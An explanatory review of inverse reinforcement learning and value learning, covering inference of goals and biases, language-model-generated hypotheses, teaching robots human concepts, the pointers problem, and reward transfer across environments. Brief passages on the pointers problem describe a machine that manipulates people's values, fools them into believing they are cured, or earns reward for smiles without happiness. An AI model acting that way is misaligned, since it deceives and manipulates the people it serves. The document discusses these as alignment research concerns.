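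Banerjee and colleagues then tried standard IRL on a simulated driver who tended to ignore ice. They gave the algorithm the true reward and let it add a bonus for driving on ice. It could also adjust the discount factor and two kinds of noise. Even so, none of the rewards available to it could reproduce the effects of the driver's inattention. The driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often, while the best-fitting IRL policy crossed one and largely avoided the other. That policy was also much noisier and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

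The method also worked for 215 simulated drivers in ten real traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company, using about 12 minutes of driving for each. But in all these tests, the researchers knew the reward and simulated the driving with the same kind of model they then fitted to it. They have not yet tried the method on human drivers.

### Where the hypotheses come from

An observer can only find explanations that are on their list of possibilities. Baker and colleagues marked three possible goals in each maze, and Banerjee and colleagues chose three possible biases in advance. If the woman goes to café A because a friend works there, an observer using the four-row table will never find that out. Several recent methods use a language model to supply the possibilities instead.

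Chen and colleagues use one to interpret stories in which two people do something together, such as eat a burrito. In their model, an action has a cost in physical effort and a cost in discomfort, which depends on the relationship:

discomfort = risk × (1 − intimacy)^γ

Risk measures how much the action exposes the two people to each other, intimacy runs from 0 to 1, and γ sets how quickly intimacy reduces the discomfort. If γ is 1 and biting from the same burrito has a risk of 4, the discomfort is 3.6 for two colleagues with an intimacy of 0.1 and 0.4 for a couple with an intimacy of 0.9. Colleagues who share a burrito this way therefore give stronger evidence than a couple would that they really wanted the burrito, or that there was no knife nearby.

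The language model reads the story and lists other things the pair could have done, such as fetching a knife or walking away. It then scores each option for effort, risk and how well it satisfies their desire. A probabilistic model with a fixed structure uses these scores to infer how much they wanted the food, how hard it would have been to avoid sharing, or how close they are.

In six experiments with 1,554 people, the correlation between the model and average human judgements was between 0.987 and 0.991. The highest correlation possible, given how consistent people's answers were, was about 0.997. When discomfort was left out, the model drew nearly the same conclusions about desire for every kind of relationship, which people don't do. When discomfort was the only cost, the model did not reproduce people's judgement that sharing a burrito is weaker evidence of intimacy when the pair are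 very hungry. Weights fitted to the food stories also predicted judgements about other stories, such as those about sharing a bed or comparing salaries, with a correlation of 0.977. These correlations are for averages over many people and stories, which are easier to predict than individual answers.

### Behaviour as a program

A language model can also write the hypotheses themselves. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, start from the observation that much everyday behaviour is routine. When someone steps into a crosswalk, we can predict what they will do next without knowing where they are going or what they believe. Their method, ROTE, represents behaviour as short computer programs:

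1. Show a language model what the agent saw and did, and ask it to write many programs that could explain this.
2. Weight each program by how well it predicts the recorded actions. The action it predicts gets probability 1 − ε, and the other actions share the remaining ε.
3. Run the programs with the most weight and combine their predictions.

The small probability ε keeps a good program from losing all its weight after one wrong prediction. With six possible actions and ε at 0.1, a correct prediction multiplies a program's weight by 0.9 and a wrong one by 0.02. One extra mistake therefore divides a program's weight by 45 relative to its rival's.

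Jha and colleagues asked ten people to act out ten scripts in a grid world, such as patrolling or moving coloured blocks. Another 25 people watched 20 steps of this behaviour and predicted the next five. ROTE predicted as accurately as these people overall, though they did better on some scripts, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. ROTE was more accurate than behaviour cloning, a language model that predicted the actions directly, and a method that infers beliefs and goals.

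This test favours programs because the participants were following scripts. ROTE also did best in a household simulator where language-model agents did chores, but there it only had to predict which of 19 tools an agent would use next. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that they predict only actions, not beliefs and goals, so a program that predicts someone's actions well doesn't necessarily show what they want.

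*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) uses programs to describe what a demonstrator is trying to achieve. Suppose someone puts a spatula and then a brush upright in a pot. The program might find all the utensils in the scene, sort them by size, and call a planner to place them upright in the pot in that order. In a kitchen with different utensils, the same program leads to different movements.

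A model that handles both images and text proposes programs after seeing one to three demonstrations. A planner then scores each program by how rational the demonstration would have been if the program were the true intention, and the model uses the scores to propose better programs. The score also favours specific programs. "Put the utensils in the pot" would also make the demonstration reasonable, but then it would be a coincidence that both utensils ended up upright and went in by size. In new scenes with new objects, Zandonati and colleagues achieved higher success rates than methods that use such a model to plan without this kind of inference, by 34 percentage points with one demonstration and 28 with three.

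Language models lengthen the list of hypotheses, but the true explanation may still be missing from it. Zandonati and colleagues also limit their robot to picking up, moving and placing objects, so their programs can't describe a demonstration that depends on pouring.

### Computation

Inference about minds takes a lot of computation, because the observer must solve a planning problem for each hypothesis, and each additional belief multiplies the number of hypotheses. In robotics, exact calculation is infeasible. Zandonati and colleagues use an approximate score for how probable a demonstration is under a given program, because finding the exact probability would mean adding up the probabilities of all the plans that could have produced it, typically an infinite number.

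Chen and colleagues keep the calculation small by considering only the few options that the language model suggests, and argue that people may do something similar. ROTE is slower than cloning for a single prediction because it must first produce its programs, but it can then run them quickly for as many steps as necessary. Other methods based on language models have to generate new text for every step.

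### Foresight and simpler models

Even when the computation is feasible, a simpler model may predict nearly as well. Baker and colleagues compared inverse planning with a rule of thumb that uses only the alien's last move and predicts that its goal is whatever lies in that direction. The rule reached correlations of 0.96 and 0.91, compared with 0.97 and 0.95 for inverse planning. The two gave similar answers on most paths.

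Inverse planning and the rule of thumb disagreed when the last move fitted two goals equally well. If the alien had gone round the wall despite the gap, people thought goal A nearly twice as likely as goal B, as inverse planning predicts. The rule of thumb rated the two goals about equally likely because it ignored the earlier steps. A small difference in the average can therefore hide a large one in the cases that distinguish the two explanations.

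A study of foresight gives a less favourable comparison. People usually look only a limited distance ahead, and how far depends on the situation, whereas standard IRL assumes that they take all future rewards into account. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) modelled 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking cars on a simulated highway. The model included several planners that shared one reward but added it up over different numbers of steps. Another part of the model learned how much weight to give each planner in each state. The method was based on adversarial IRL, a relative of GAIL that is meant to recover a reward. The table gives the share of people's actions that each model predicted correctly in new episodes.

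| Model | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed planning depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Depth that varies between episodes | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Depth that varies with the state | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Behaviour cloning | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Modelling foresight clearly improves on standard IRL, though each round of training takes at least four times as much processor time. But cloning, which models neither rewards nor planning, predicts better still. When the models acted on their own, the success rates of the one with state-dependent foresight were slightly closer to people's than those of cloning. Its average error was 17.8 percentage points on the road and 11.9 on the highway, compared with 19.0 and 14.1 for cloning.

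Cloning can't show what people want or how far ahead they look, so the extra structure may still be worth having if it gets these right. The evidence that it does is mixed. Kim and colleagues found that rewards from their method and from standard adversarial IRL correlated at about 0.75 on the road and 0.86 on the highway. Rewards from two runs of their method correlated only slightly more, at about 0.80 and 0.87. The better model of planning therefore improved the predictions but changed the inferred rewards little.

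They also compared the inferred depth with questionnaire scores. On the highway, people who scored higher for motor impulsivity, a tendency to act without thinking, changed their depth more when they were near another car. The correlation was 0.42 after adjusting for their task scores, but the estimates of this change agreed poorly between training runs. On the road, more anxious people varied their depth less. That correlation was −0.30, and it was no longer statistically significant after the same adjustment.

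Predicting more of the same behaviour is a poor test of a model of someone's mind. After a month of the woman's visits to café A, an observer who ignores beliefs and one who allows for a lasting false belief both give a 90% probability that she will go there tomorrow. If a friend then tells her that B is open, the first observer's estimate stays at 90%, while the second's falls to about 72%. Her next few choices would help show which observer was right. Kim and colleagues suggest testing foresight in a similar way, by putting people under time pressure and seeing whether the inferred planning depth changes.

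## The case for learning a person's concepts first

An observer who allows for false beliefs and short-sighted plans still has to describe those beliefs and plans in some set of terms. Suppose the commuter wants a quiet room and doesn't care whether it is at Home or Work. Each day builders make one of the two places noisy, Home on 70% of days and Work on the rest, and the commuter always goes to the quiet one. An observer who knows nothing about noise sees the commuter choose Work 70% of the time. If the observer treats each day as a separate choice by a Boltzmann-rational commuter at temperature 1, they will infer that a day at Work is worth 0.85 more to the commuter than a day at Home.

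Watching for longer only makes this number more precise. When the builders finish at Home and move to Work for good, the observer still expects the commuter to go to Work on 70% of days, but the commuter stays at Home every day. The observer's mistake is to write the reward in terms of Home and Work, which can't express what this commuter wants, however good the data are.

### Teaching the concepts separately

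Researchers have usually handled this in one of two ways. Some choose the features by hand, as Ziebart and colleagues did with their 22 features of roads. That makes learning efficient, but no designer can foresee everything people might care about. Others give a neural network the raw state, such as the position of every object and joint, and train it to learn the relevant features and the reward at the same time.

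The second approach leaves nothing out, but it makes the data much harder to interpret. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) describe a person who shows a robot how to carry a cup past a laptop without going over it. The person may want to protect the laptop, but the robot could also conclude that they want the cup upright or that they like curved paths.

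In *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, Bobu and Peng (2022) point out that demonstrations show how to do a task but not what matters for doing it. They therefore propose that a robot first ask for input about its representation, the set of concepts in which it describes the world, and only then learn a reward from demonstrations or corrections. Once the robot has a concept, it can use it in other tasks too.

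People can teach concepts in several ways:

- They can put a number on how strongly a concept applies in each situation. This takes a lot of work, and people are imprecise at it.
- They can give a feature trace, which means guiding the robot from a state where the concept applies strongly to one where it doesn't.
- They can use words, if the designer already knows a good set of dimensions. For example, psychologists describe emotions by how pleasant, intense and dominant they are. A robot that places "happy" and "sad" on these scales can also make sense of emotions in between.
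- They can do a calibration task, whose only purpose is to bring the robot's representation closer to theirs.

The robot also has to notice when it lacks a concept. Suppose someone pushes its arm away from a laptop, but the robot's only concept is height above the table. It can work out the most efficient push that would have changed the height by the same amount. If the real push was far less efficient, the person was probably trying to change something else, and the robot should ask for a new concept. Bobu and Peng acknowledge that a clumsy push by an inexperienced user can look the same. The robot can also fail to notice a missing concept if its representation is very flexible, because almost any push will then have some explanation.

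### A robot arm and a laptop

Bobu and colleagues tested feature traces on a robot arm with seven joints. To teach it what "close to the laptop" means, a person puts the robot's hand above the laptop and leads it away until the distance feels comfortable. A neural network then learns to give each state a number, φ, by making the following probability as high as possible for every pair of states in the trace:

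probability that the earlier state ranks higher = exp(φ(earlier)) / (exp(φ(earlier)) + exp(φ(later)))

The training also encourages all traces to start at the same high value and end at the same low one. A trace had 31 states on average, which gives 465 pairs, so ten traces provide more than 4,000 comparisons.

Twelve people with technical backgrounds who were new to the method each taught three concepts, using ten traces per concept. Because of the pandemic, they dragged a simulated arm with a mouse. The errors in their concepts were much closer to an expert's than to an untrained network's.

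Bobu and colleagues then compared rewards built from such concepts with rewards that maximum entropy IRL learned from demonstrations. In one set of tests, the robot already had two concepts and needed a third. In the other, it started with none, and the true reward depended on one, two or three concepts.

| What the robot lacked | Who taught the concepts | Accuracy of the reward, compared with IRL |
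|---|---|---|
| One concept | Expert | Better with every amount of data |
| One concept | Novices | Better |
| All concepts | Expert | Better overall, but IRL caught up when the reward had only one concept |
| All concepts | Novices | No reliable difference |

For the reward with three concepts, the method had up to 30 traces and three demonstrations, or about 1,100 recorded states, while IRL had up to 30 demonstrations, or about 1,900 states, so the method's advantage did not come from having more data. The last row is less discouraging than it looks, because IRL learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm even when novices taught the concepts in simulation. Still, it shows that poor concepts can cancel the benefit of learning them first.

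All these tests were favourable in that the researchers built the true rewards from the same concepts they asked people to teach. People at home would have to work out for themselves what the robot was missing. They may also not know how to give a trace for something as abstract as comfort, as Bobu and colleagues note.

### A score for representations

Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, define the goal mathematically. A good representation should capture everything relevant to the task and nothing irrelevant. It should also take little human effort to learn, and people should be able to understand it. They score a robot's representation as follows:

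alignment = −(smallest squared error in recovering the person's concepts) − λ × (number of quantities in the robot's representation)

The error is summed over all situations, and λ sets how much to penalise size. The robot may use only weighted sums of its own quantities to recover the person's concepts. A more complicated translation might be more accurate, but the robot would need many more examples from the person to learn it.

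The commuter's world has four situations, because the commuter can be in either place and either place can be the noisy one. The commuter's only concept is whether the room is quiet, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The table shows the scores of three representations with λ at 0.1.

| Questions the robot can answer | Error | Quantities | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the commuter at Work? | 1.50 | 1 | −1.60 |
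| Is the commuter at Work? Is Home the noisy place? | 1.33 | 2 | −1.53 |
| Is the room quiet? | 0 | 1 | −0.10 |

The representation in the second row is enough to work out whether the room is quiet, but no weighted sum of its two answers gives the result. Raw data often have the same problem. A camera image may contain everything a person cares about in a form a robot can't easily use.

Few studies have measured anything like this score. In their survey, Bobu, Peng and colleagues report that using taught concepts instead of raw states in the robot arm experiments cut the error to about a third, though noisy concepts brought no such gain. Another team combined people's task data with extra training tasks for the network, and got up to 60% better alignment than with raw observations.

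The score defines success but doesn't provide a method for achieving it. Nobody can observe a person's concepts directly, and Bobu, Peng and colleagues say that finding the best of all possible representations is intractable. Their definition also uses the person's concepts as the standard, even where those concepts are crude.

### When the person's picture is too simple

People often plan with a simplified picture of their surroundings, which Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues call a construal in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023). For example, a pedestrian who doesn't distinguish the bike lane from the pavement may stand in the bike lane. An observer who assumes the pedestrian makes that distinction might conclude that the pedestrian wants to be hit by a bicycle.

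In their main example, a pedestrian wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant. Sometimes the bakery is in a closed courtyard, and the only way in is through a building that the pedestrian doesn't realise is unlocked. The pedestrian then goes to the restaurant. Standard IRL assumes that people plan with the true dynamics, so it treats this as evidence that the pedestrian prefers fast food. Rane and colleagues instead infer the reward and the construal together:

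P(reward, construal | path) ∝ P(path | reward, construal) × P(reward, construal)

Suppose we see the pedestrian go to the bakery once, when it is on an open street, and to the restaurant twice, when the bakery is in a courtyard. Assume that people who think they can reach both places choose their preferred one 90% of the time, and that we initially consider the two preferences equally likely. If we assume that the pedestrian knows about the unlocked buildings, the probability that they prefer the bakery falls to 10%. If we instead start with a 50% probability that they don't know, the probability that they prefer the bakery rises to 83%, and the probability that they don't know rises to 92%.

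The different locations make this possible. In the previous section, an observer who watched a woman walk to the same café every day could never rule out a lasting false belief. Here, the trip on the open street reveals the pedestrian's preference because the unlocked buildings don't affect that trip.

Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much value an observer can lose by ignoring construals. The limit is proportional to the largest mismatch between the real dynamics and the person's picture of them, and to γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. This last term is 90 when γ is 0.9, and 9,900 when γ is 0.99. In the worst case, small misunderstandings can therefore matter a great deal when the person cares about the distant future.

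One test of joint inference used simulated people who walked through mazes with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Some obstacles had notches that a person could walk through. In the hardest case, the person preferred the pink goal but ignored the notches, and so reached it in only one maze out of three. Standard IRL assigned a high probability to a preference for yellow, while joint inference correctly identified the preference for pink.

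They then showed the same paths to 100 participants and asked which goal each person preferred. In the hardest case 70% were right, and in the three easier cases at least 98% were. Their answers correlated at 0.97 with joint inference and 0.76 with standard IRL, but each correlation rests on only four cases. Participants had read in the instructions that people might overlook the notches and that some goals would then seem out of reach, so the experiment shows that most people can use this explanation once they have it, but doesn't show that they would think of it themselves.

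Rane and colleagues describe the problem as one of concepts, but their mathematics represents a construal only as a different set of dynamics. An observer could therefore treat it as a false belief about where one can walk, like the beliefs in the previous section. The observer in the mazes also knew about the notches in advance and only had to decide whether the walker did. Helping someone is harder when they care about something the observer has no term for.

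### The pointers problem

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who writes on LessWrong, described this difficulty in 2020 and called it the pointers problem. Wentworth argues that most human values concern latent variables in people's own models of the world. Latent variables are quantities that a model uses to explain what we observe but that we never observe directly. For example, we infer a friend's happiness from smiles and conversations, but we want the friend to be happy, not just to look happy.

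Behaviour often can't show whether someone values a latent variable or the evidence for it. Suppose Maria values her friend's happiness at 10 and his unhappiness at 0, and he is happy 90% of the time when he smiles and 20% of the time when he doesn't. As long as her actions don't change how reliable his smiles are, she will make the same choices as someone who cares only about his expression and values a smile at 9 and no smile at 2. But a machine that has learned the reward for smiles gains 7 if it makes him smile without making him any happier, even though Maria places no value on that change.

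People also value things they will never affect, such as the happiness of strangers on another continent, and their actions reveal little about these values. Some latent variables may not correspond to anything real. If someone wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, it is unclear what a machine should do for them. The machine could adopt the person's model of the world, but then it would make worse predictions. If it uses a better model, that model may not contain what the person values.

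Abram Demski, in a follow-up that is also called *The Pointers Problem*, separates several related problems:

- *Amplified values*: People can check only a small part of what a plan would lead to, so the plan that looks best to them may not be the best. We need to say what it would mean to apply their values more thoroughly than they can.
- *Compressed pointers*: Nobody can write out all human values, so we need a short instruction that gets a machine to learn them.
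- *Identifiability*: Many combinations of values and irrationality fit the same behaviour.
- *Ontology mismatch*: A complete account of someone's values would still be in that person's terms, which the machine may not share. Demski considers this Wentworth's main point.
- *Manipulation*: A machine that tries to satisfy human values may change them into values that are easier to satisfy.

Demski illustrates the mismatch with depression. We talk about depression as a single hidden condition, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce each other. In the example, people can only think of it as one condition, while a machine knows about the separate problems but has no concept of depression. We would want the machine to use its better knowledge to help people rather than just convince them that they have been cured.

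Wentworth suggests looking for the best translation between the two models. Demski replies that there may not be a good one, and that a machine should then recognise this instead of using a bad one. Demski would have the machine use models that, by people's own standards, track what they care about. For example, you can trust an excellent psychiatrist to judge how depressed you are without understanding the psychiatrist's theory, as long as you have good reason to think the judgements track the truth. If the psychiatrist only had to get you to agree, they could do that by fooling you.

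### Replies to the ghost example

Demski changes the ghost example to answer the objection that if there are no ghosts, nobody has to make them happy. In the new version, people justify honesty, hard work and not killing relatives by saying that these please the ghosts of their ancestors. On learning that there are no ghosts, they might keep these values and drop the explanation. They might keep only the values that never depended on ghosts, such as the enjoyment of dancing. Or they might try to work out what they would have valued without the belief. They may not trust their first reaction, so predicting it perfectly wouldn't be enough for a machine to work out what they would endorse after careful thought.

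A reader of Demski's essay objected that most of our values don't depend on any single concept, so someone who stops believing in ghosts will go on protecting their family. This is a good reason to expect most changes in our worldview to leave most of our values intact. It is less reassuring if many of the machine's concepts differ from ours at once.

Another reader questioned whether people have precise values for a machine to find. On this view, human values are vague, and people also have opinions about how others should interpret them. Learning someone's concepts would then partly mean asking what they would accept as a fair interpretation. Demski also doubts that a machine always has to solve the mismatch. It might be enough for the machine to follow a policy that people have good reason to expect will turn out well.

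### Values that explain other values

People care about far more than they ever get to show, and Wentworth's strangers are one case of this general problem. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in the bedroom. Most people have never had the chance to act on this wish. Yet de Font-Reaulx is confident that a stranger, Emmanuel Macron's cousin, shares it, because a scorpion would threaten other things the cousin surely values, such as health.

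De Font-Reaulx concludes that human values have a generative structure, in which we value many things because we expect them to lead to others. If we know someone's basic values and what they believe about causes, we can work out how they would value an outcome that has never happened:

value of an outcome = its intrinsic value + the sum of its impacts on other outcomes

The impact of one outcome on another is the difference in the second outcome's expected value between the case where the first happens and the case where it doesn't. For example, Miriam is deciding whether to have a flu vaccine. Suppose having the flu is worth −100 to her and not having it is worth 0, and she thinks the vaccine would cut her risk from 10% to 4%. The impact is then −4 − (−10) = 6. If the injection itself is worth −2, being vaccinated is worth 6 − 2 = 4 to her. If she thought she was already immune, being vaccinated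 would be worth −2.

The same reasoning applies to an unprecedented catastrophe, where there is no past behaviour to learn from. Predictions from other people's choices work well for music, where a service like Spotify can compare many similar listeners, but they are least reliable in new situations.

De Font-Reaulx argues that IRL loses this structure. An algorithm that observes Miriam getting vaccinated may infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, not that she wants to avoid the flu. This is a fair criticism of many reward functions, but IRL does distinguish between rewards and the value of what leads to them. Under reward A, going to Work is valuable even though only being at Work is rewarded. However, reward B, which is given for the journey itself, explains the same behaviour. Knowing which outcomes people usually want for their own sake would help to choose between the two.

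Inferring basic values from instrumental ones is also uncertain. Miriam, for example, may have got the vaccine because her employer required it. And the predictions depend on the person's beliefs, which may be wrong. De Font-Reaulx asks whether a machine should help someone smoke if they value smoking only because they think it is harmless, and leaves the question open.

### Concepts from pretraining

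Perhaps learning a person's concepts doesn't need a separate stage. Large models learn from human writing and images, and human concepts are useful for predicting what people write. Such a model may already have the concept of a quiet room, in which case we could tell it that the commuter wants one.

The burrito study by Chen and colleagues supports this view, because nobody had to use traces or demonstrations to teach their language model about social risk. But burritos and coworkers are familiar topics, and a robot may need concepts that are specific to one user or hard to put into words.

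Results from robotics are less favourable to learning without human guidance. Bobu, Peng and colleagues describe a comparison in which representations learned with human supervision were usually better aligned than unsupervised ones, which were sometimes worse than raw observations.

Tian, Wu and colleagues combine the two approaches in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024). One of their robots often picked up a bag of crisps by squeezing the middle, but the user wanted the crisps to stay whole. The usual remedy is to learn a reward from people's rankings of many examples of the robot's behaviour, but this is slow. Collecting 200 rankings for one task took about a day.

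Tian and colleagues start with a pretrained vision model and use all the human feedback to adjust its representation. People rank three videos by preference, and the model learns to place videos of similar quality close together. The reward then measures how closely the robot's behaviour matches preferred behaviour in the adjusted representation. Using a reward learned from only 20 human rankings, they generated many more rankings automatically and trained the robot on those. Across three tasks with real objects, the method needed a fifth as much human preference data. Pretraining evidently provides much of what the robot needs, but a little human feedback about what matters to the user still helps.

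Even a model that understands a person's words may not know how to help them. In *The Pointer Resolution Problem*, Jozdien (2024) imagines meeting an eighteenth-century altruist who is deciding whether to eat meat and asks whether animals have souls. We know what "soul" means. We could answer the question as asked, or explain that the altruist's real concern is better described in terms of welfare and moral status, but they might walk away before we finish explaining.

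## Does a recovered reward hold in a new environment?

The main advantage claimed for a reward over a copied policy is that the reward should still be right when circumstances change. Economists have long needed this. Cao and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas's argument that people's decision rules change when government policy changes, so a model of the old rules can't predict the effects of the change. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a tax on financial trades. Predicting its effect requires knowing how much investors want to trade.

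Suppose the commuter travels by pressing one of two buttons, "stay" and "go". Reward A gives 1 for each step that begins at Work, while reward B gives 9 for pressing "go" at Home and −9 for pressing it at Work. The two rewards explain the commuter's behaviour equally well. Then someone swaps the buttons at Home but not at Work, so "stay" now takes the commuter from Home to Work and "go" leaves them at Home.

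| After the swap | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Best button at Home | stay | go |
| Best button at Work | stay | go |
| Value of this plan from Home, by its own reward | 9 | 90 |
| Value of this plan from Home, by reward A | 9 | 0 |

Under reward B, the commuter can now collect 9 on every step by pressing "go" at Home and staying there. Leaving Work to do this is worthwhile, because the trip gives −9 once and the later rewards, which total 90 from arrival at Home, are still worth 81 when discounted back to Work. If reward A is the true one, a machine that inferred reward B would do worse than a copy of the old policy. Both would get stuck at Home if they started there, but a copy that started at Work would stay, while the machine would leave and get stuck at Home.

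Reward B fails because it attaches the 9 to a button. If it instead gave 9 for getting from Home to Work by either button, and subtracted 9 for the trip back, the best plan after the swap would be the same as under reward A. Skalse and Abate prove that potential shaping that depends on where the agent actually ends up preserves the agent's preferences under any dynamics, provided the discount factor stays the same. But an observer who watched the commuter only before the swap can't tell the two versions of reward B apart, because "go" always led from Home to Work then.

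### Why a tiny change can be enough

Skalse and Abate prove that the problem is general. Suppose we learn a reward in one environment and use it in another whose dynamics differ, even in a single state. Under all three standard behavioural models, some rewards that fit the old behaviour have the wrong best policies in the new environment. The STARC distance between two rewards that fit can be 1, the maximum. They prove the same for any change in the discount factor, unless the agent's actions have no effect on what happens next.

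Even a tiny change to the environment can do this much damage. Suppose the buttons are back to normal, but one train in a thousand now turns back and leaves the commuter at Home. This never happened before, so we can't tell from the old behaviour how much the commuter would mind. A reward that subtracts 100,000 whenever a train turns back fits that behaviour as well as reward A does. In the new environment, the penalty averages 100 per attempt to travel, so the best plan is never to leave Home. If trains turned back only once in a million trips, a penalty of 100 million would have the same effect.

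A recovered reward can also fail when the discount factor changes, because potential shaping moves reward earlier or later in time, and the amounts balance only at the original discount factor. For example, a reward might give the commuter −900 for going to Work, 101 for each step of staying there, and 1,001 for leaving. With a discount factor of 0.9, going to Work and staying is worth −900 + 909 = 9, the same as under reward A. With a discount factor of 0.89, it is worth −900 + 817 = −83, so the commuter should stay at Home.

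These worst-case results prove that some rewards that fit the behaviour will transfer badly, but not that a typical one will. Few people would believe in a penalty of 100,000 for a train that turns back. Skalse and Abate note that one could restrict the analysis to rewards that are likely to be true, such as simple ones or ones that are zero in most places.

Limiting the size of the rewards alone helps. If every reward in the train example must lie between −1 and 1, the possibility of turning back can change the average reward for a trip by at most 0.002. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) prove a similar general result for agents that trade reward against randomness. When the rewards are bounded, a reward learned from one expert transfers to similar dynamics with a limited loss, and the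 loss grows with the difference between the two environments. This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate, who put no limit on the rewards.

### Watching the same agent in two environments

For larger changes, the observer needs more evidence. Cao and colleagues prove that observing behaviour in two environments can be enough. Suppose two maximum-causal-entropy agents have the same reward but different discount factors or dynamics. If the environments differ enough, only one reward fits both agents' behaviour, apart from an added constant.

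In the commuter example, suppose reward A is the true one and we watch the commuter for a long time before and after the swap. At Work, they press "stay" 71% of the time in both periods. At Home, they press "go" 71% of the time before the swap and "stay" 71% of the time after it. At temperature 1, pressing a button 71% of the time means it is worth 0.9 more than the other.

Let b be the extra reward for pressing "go" instead of "stay" at Home, and w the extra reward for pressing "stay" instead of "go" at Work. Let g be the advantage, before the swap, of starting the next step at Work instead of at Home, and h the same advantage after the swap. Then

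before: b + g = 0.9 at Home, and w + g = 0.9 at Work

after: h − b = 0.9 at Home, and w + h = 0.9 at Work

The two equations for Work imply that g and h are equal. The equations for Home then imply that b is 0, so g is 0.9 and w is 0. The buttons carry no reward, and being at Work is worth 0.9 / 0.9 = 1 more than being at Home. Both lead to the same two places, so this difference must come from the reward for the current step. The result is reward A, up to a constant.

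Choosing between only rewards A and B takes far less evidence. After the swap, a commuter with reward B would press "stay" at Home on fewer than one morning in a billion, so one such press practically rules out reward B.

Cao and colleagues' condition is hard to check directly, so Rolland and colleagues derive an equivalent test. For each action a, they place two tables side by side:

I − γ₁T₁(a) and I − γ₂T₂(a)

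Here T₁(a) and T₂(a) contain the transition probabilities in the two environments, and γ₁ and γ₂ are the discount factors. Stacking these pairs for all the actions gives one large table. With n states, the two experts determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the table's rank (its number of independent rows) is 2n − 1. The commuter's two environments meet this condition, with a rank of 3. So did all 100 cases in which Rolland and colleagues randomly generated the dynamics, with 18 states and 5 actions.

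No number of environments is enough if the state includes something the agent can't influence, such as the weather. The commuter can't make rain more or less likely, so their choices don't reveal whether they love it or hate it, and we don't need to know that to predict what they'll choose. Rolland and colleagues therefore ask a less demanding question, whether every reward that fits the observed environments leads to the right behaviour in a particular new one. They prove that this is true if and only if watching an expert in the new environment would not narrow the set of rewards any further.

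One test used a grid where wind pushes the agent around. The state included the wind's direction, so the reward could not be fully identified, but observing four experts who faced different patterns of wind was enough to train an optimal agent for other patterns. A model of a firm that decides how much to invest gave a similar result. Observing two experts gave a rank of only 552, when full identification needed 799, but the rewards that fit still predicted behaviour in a much more volatile economy.

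### When the evidence is finite

These results assume that the observer knows each expert's policy exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show how badly a recovered reward can transfer without that assumption. Their example resembles a commuter whose buttons hardly work. In one city the commuter ends up at Home 75% of the time whatever they press. In another the figure is about 25%, and one button changes it very slightly. The two cities pass the rank test. But the commuter's choices make almost no difference, so they press the buttons almost at random, and reward A and its opposite fit that behaviour nearly equally well. An observer who picks the wrong reward will predict the opposite of what the commuter does in a city where the buttons work.

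Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the pass-or-fail test with an angle, θ. Each environment hides certain changes to the reward, in the sense that they leave behaviour there the same. The angle measures how different the two environments are in what they hide, leaving aside the added constant that every environment hides. If the recovered reward nearly explains both experts, then

loss in any new environment ≤ C × (error in explaining the experts) / sin²(θ/2)

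where C is a constant that depends on the problem. Two environments that hide very different things therefore give a much better guarantee than two similar ones.

The constant C is enormous, however. For a world as small as the commuter's, with rewards between −1 and 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and an entropy weight of 1, the formula gives more than a thousand trillion. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large, but the bound covers the worst case. In their experiments, they learned a reward from one expert in a north wind and another in an east wind. They tested it in a south wind, and in a world without wind where they had reassigned the actions, much like the commuter's swapped buttons. The reward transferred better when the winds were stronger, as the theory predicts, and when there were more demonstrations.

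### Choosing where to watch

If two environments can be much more informative than one, it makes sense to choose them carefully. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider cases where the environment is easy to change but an expert's time is expensive. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily change an object's weight or a surface's friction, but needs a skilled operator for each demonstration.

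Their method has two phases:

1. Ask for demonstrations in each available environment in turn, until there is enough data for a rough estimate of the reward.
2. From then on, choose the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain, ask for a demonstration there, and update the estimate.

Villin and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They prove that, after a long enough first phase, the largest loss in any of the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many independent quantities the environments can reveal about the reward, not on how many environments there are. If most of the environments are redundant, the corresponding guarantee for cycling through them in turn gets worse as their number grows. In an environment outside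 the available set, there can be a further error that more demonstrations can't reduce. It comes from any part of the reward that matters in the new environment but that none of the available ones reveals.

One experiment used sets of ten environments, each with 20 states and 5 actions, and gave each method 100 demonstrations. In the evenly varied sets, rewards transferred about equally poorly between any two environments. In the unevenly varied sets, some environments were much more alike than others. The table shows the largest loss in 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100.

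| Method | Evenly varied | Unevenly varied |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice without the first phase | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice with both phases | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier method for choosing environments | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| IRL, taking turns | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| One policy copied from experts in many environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |

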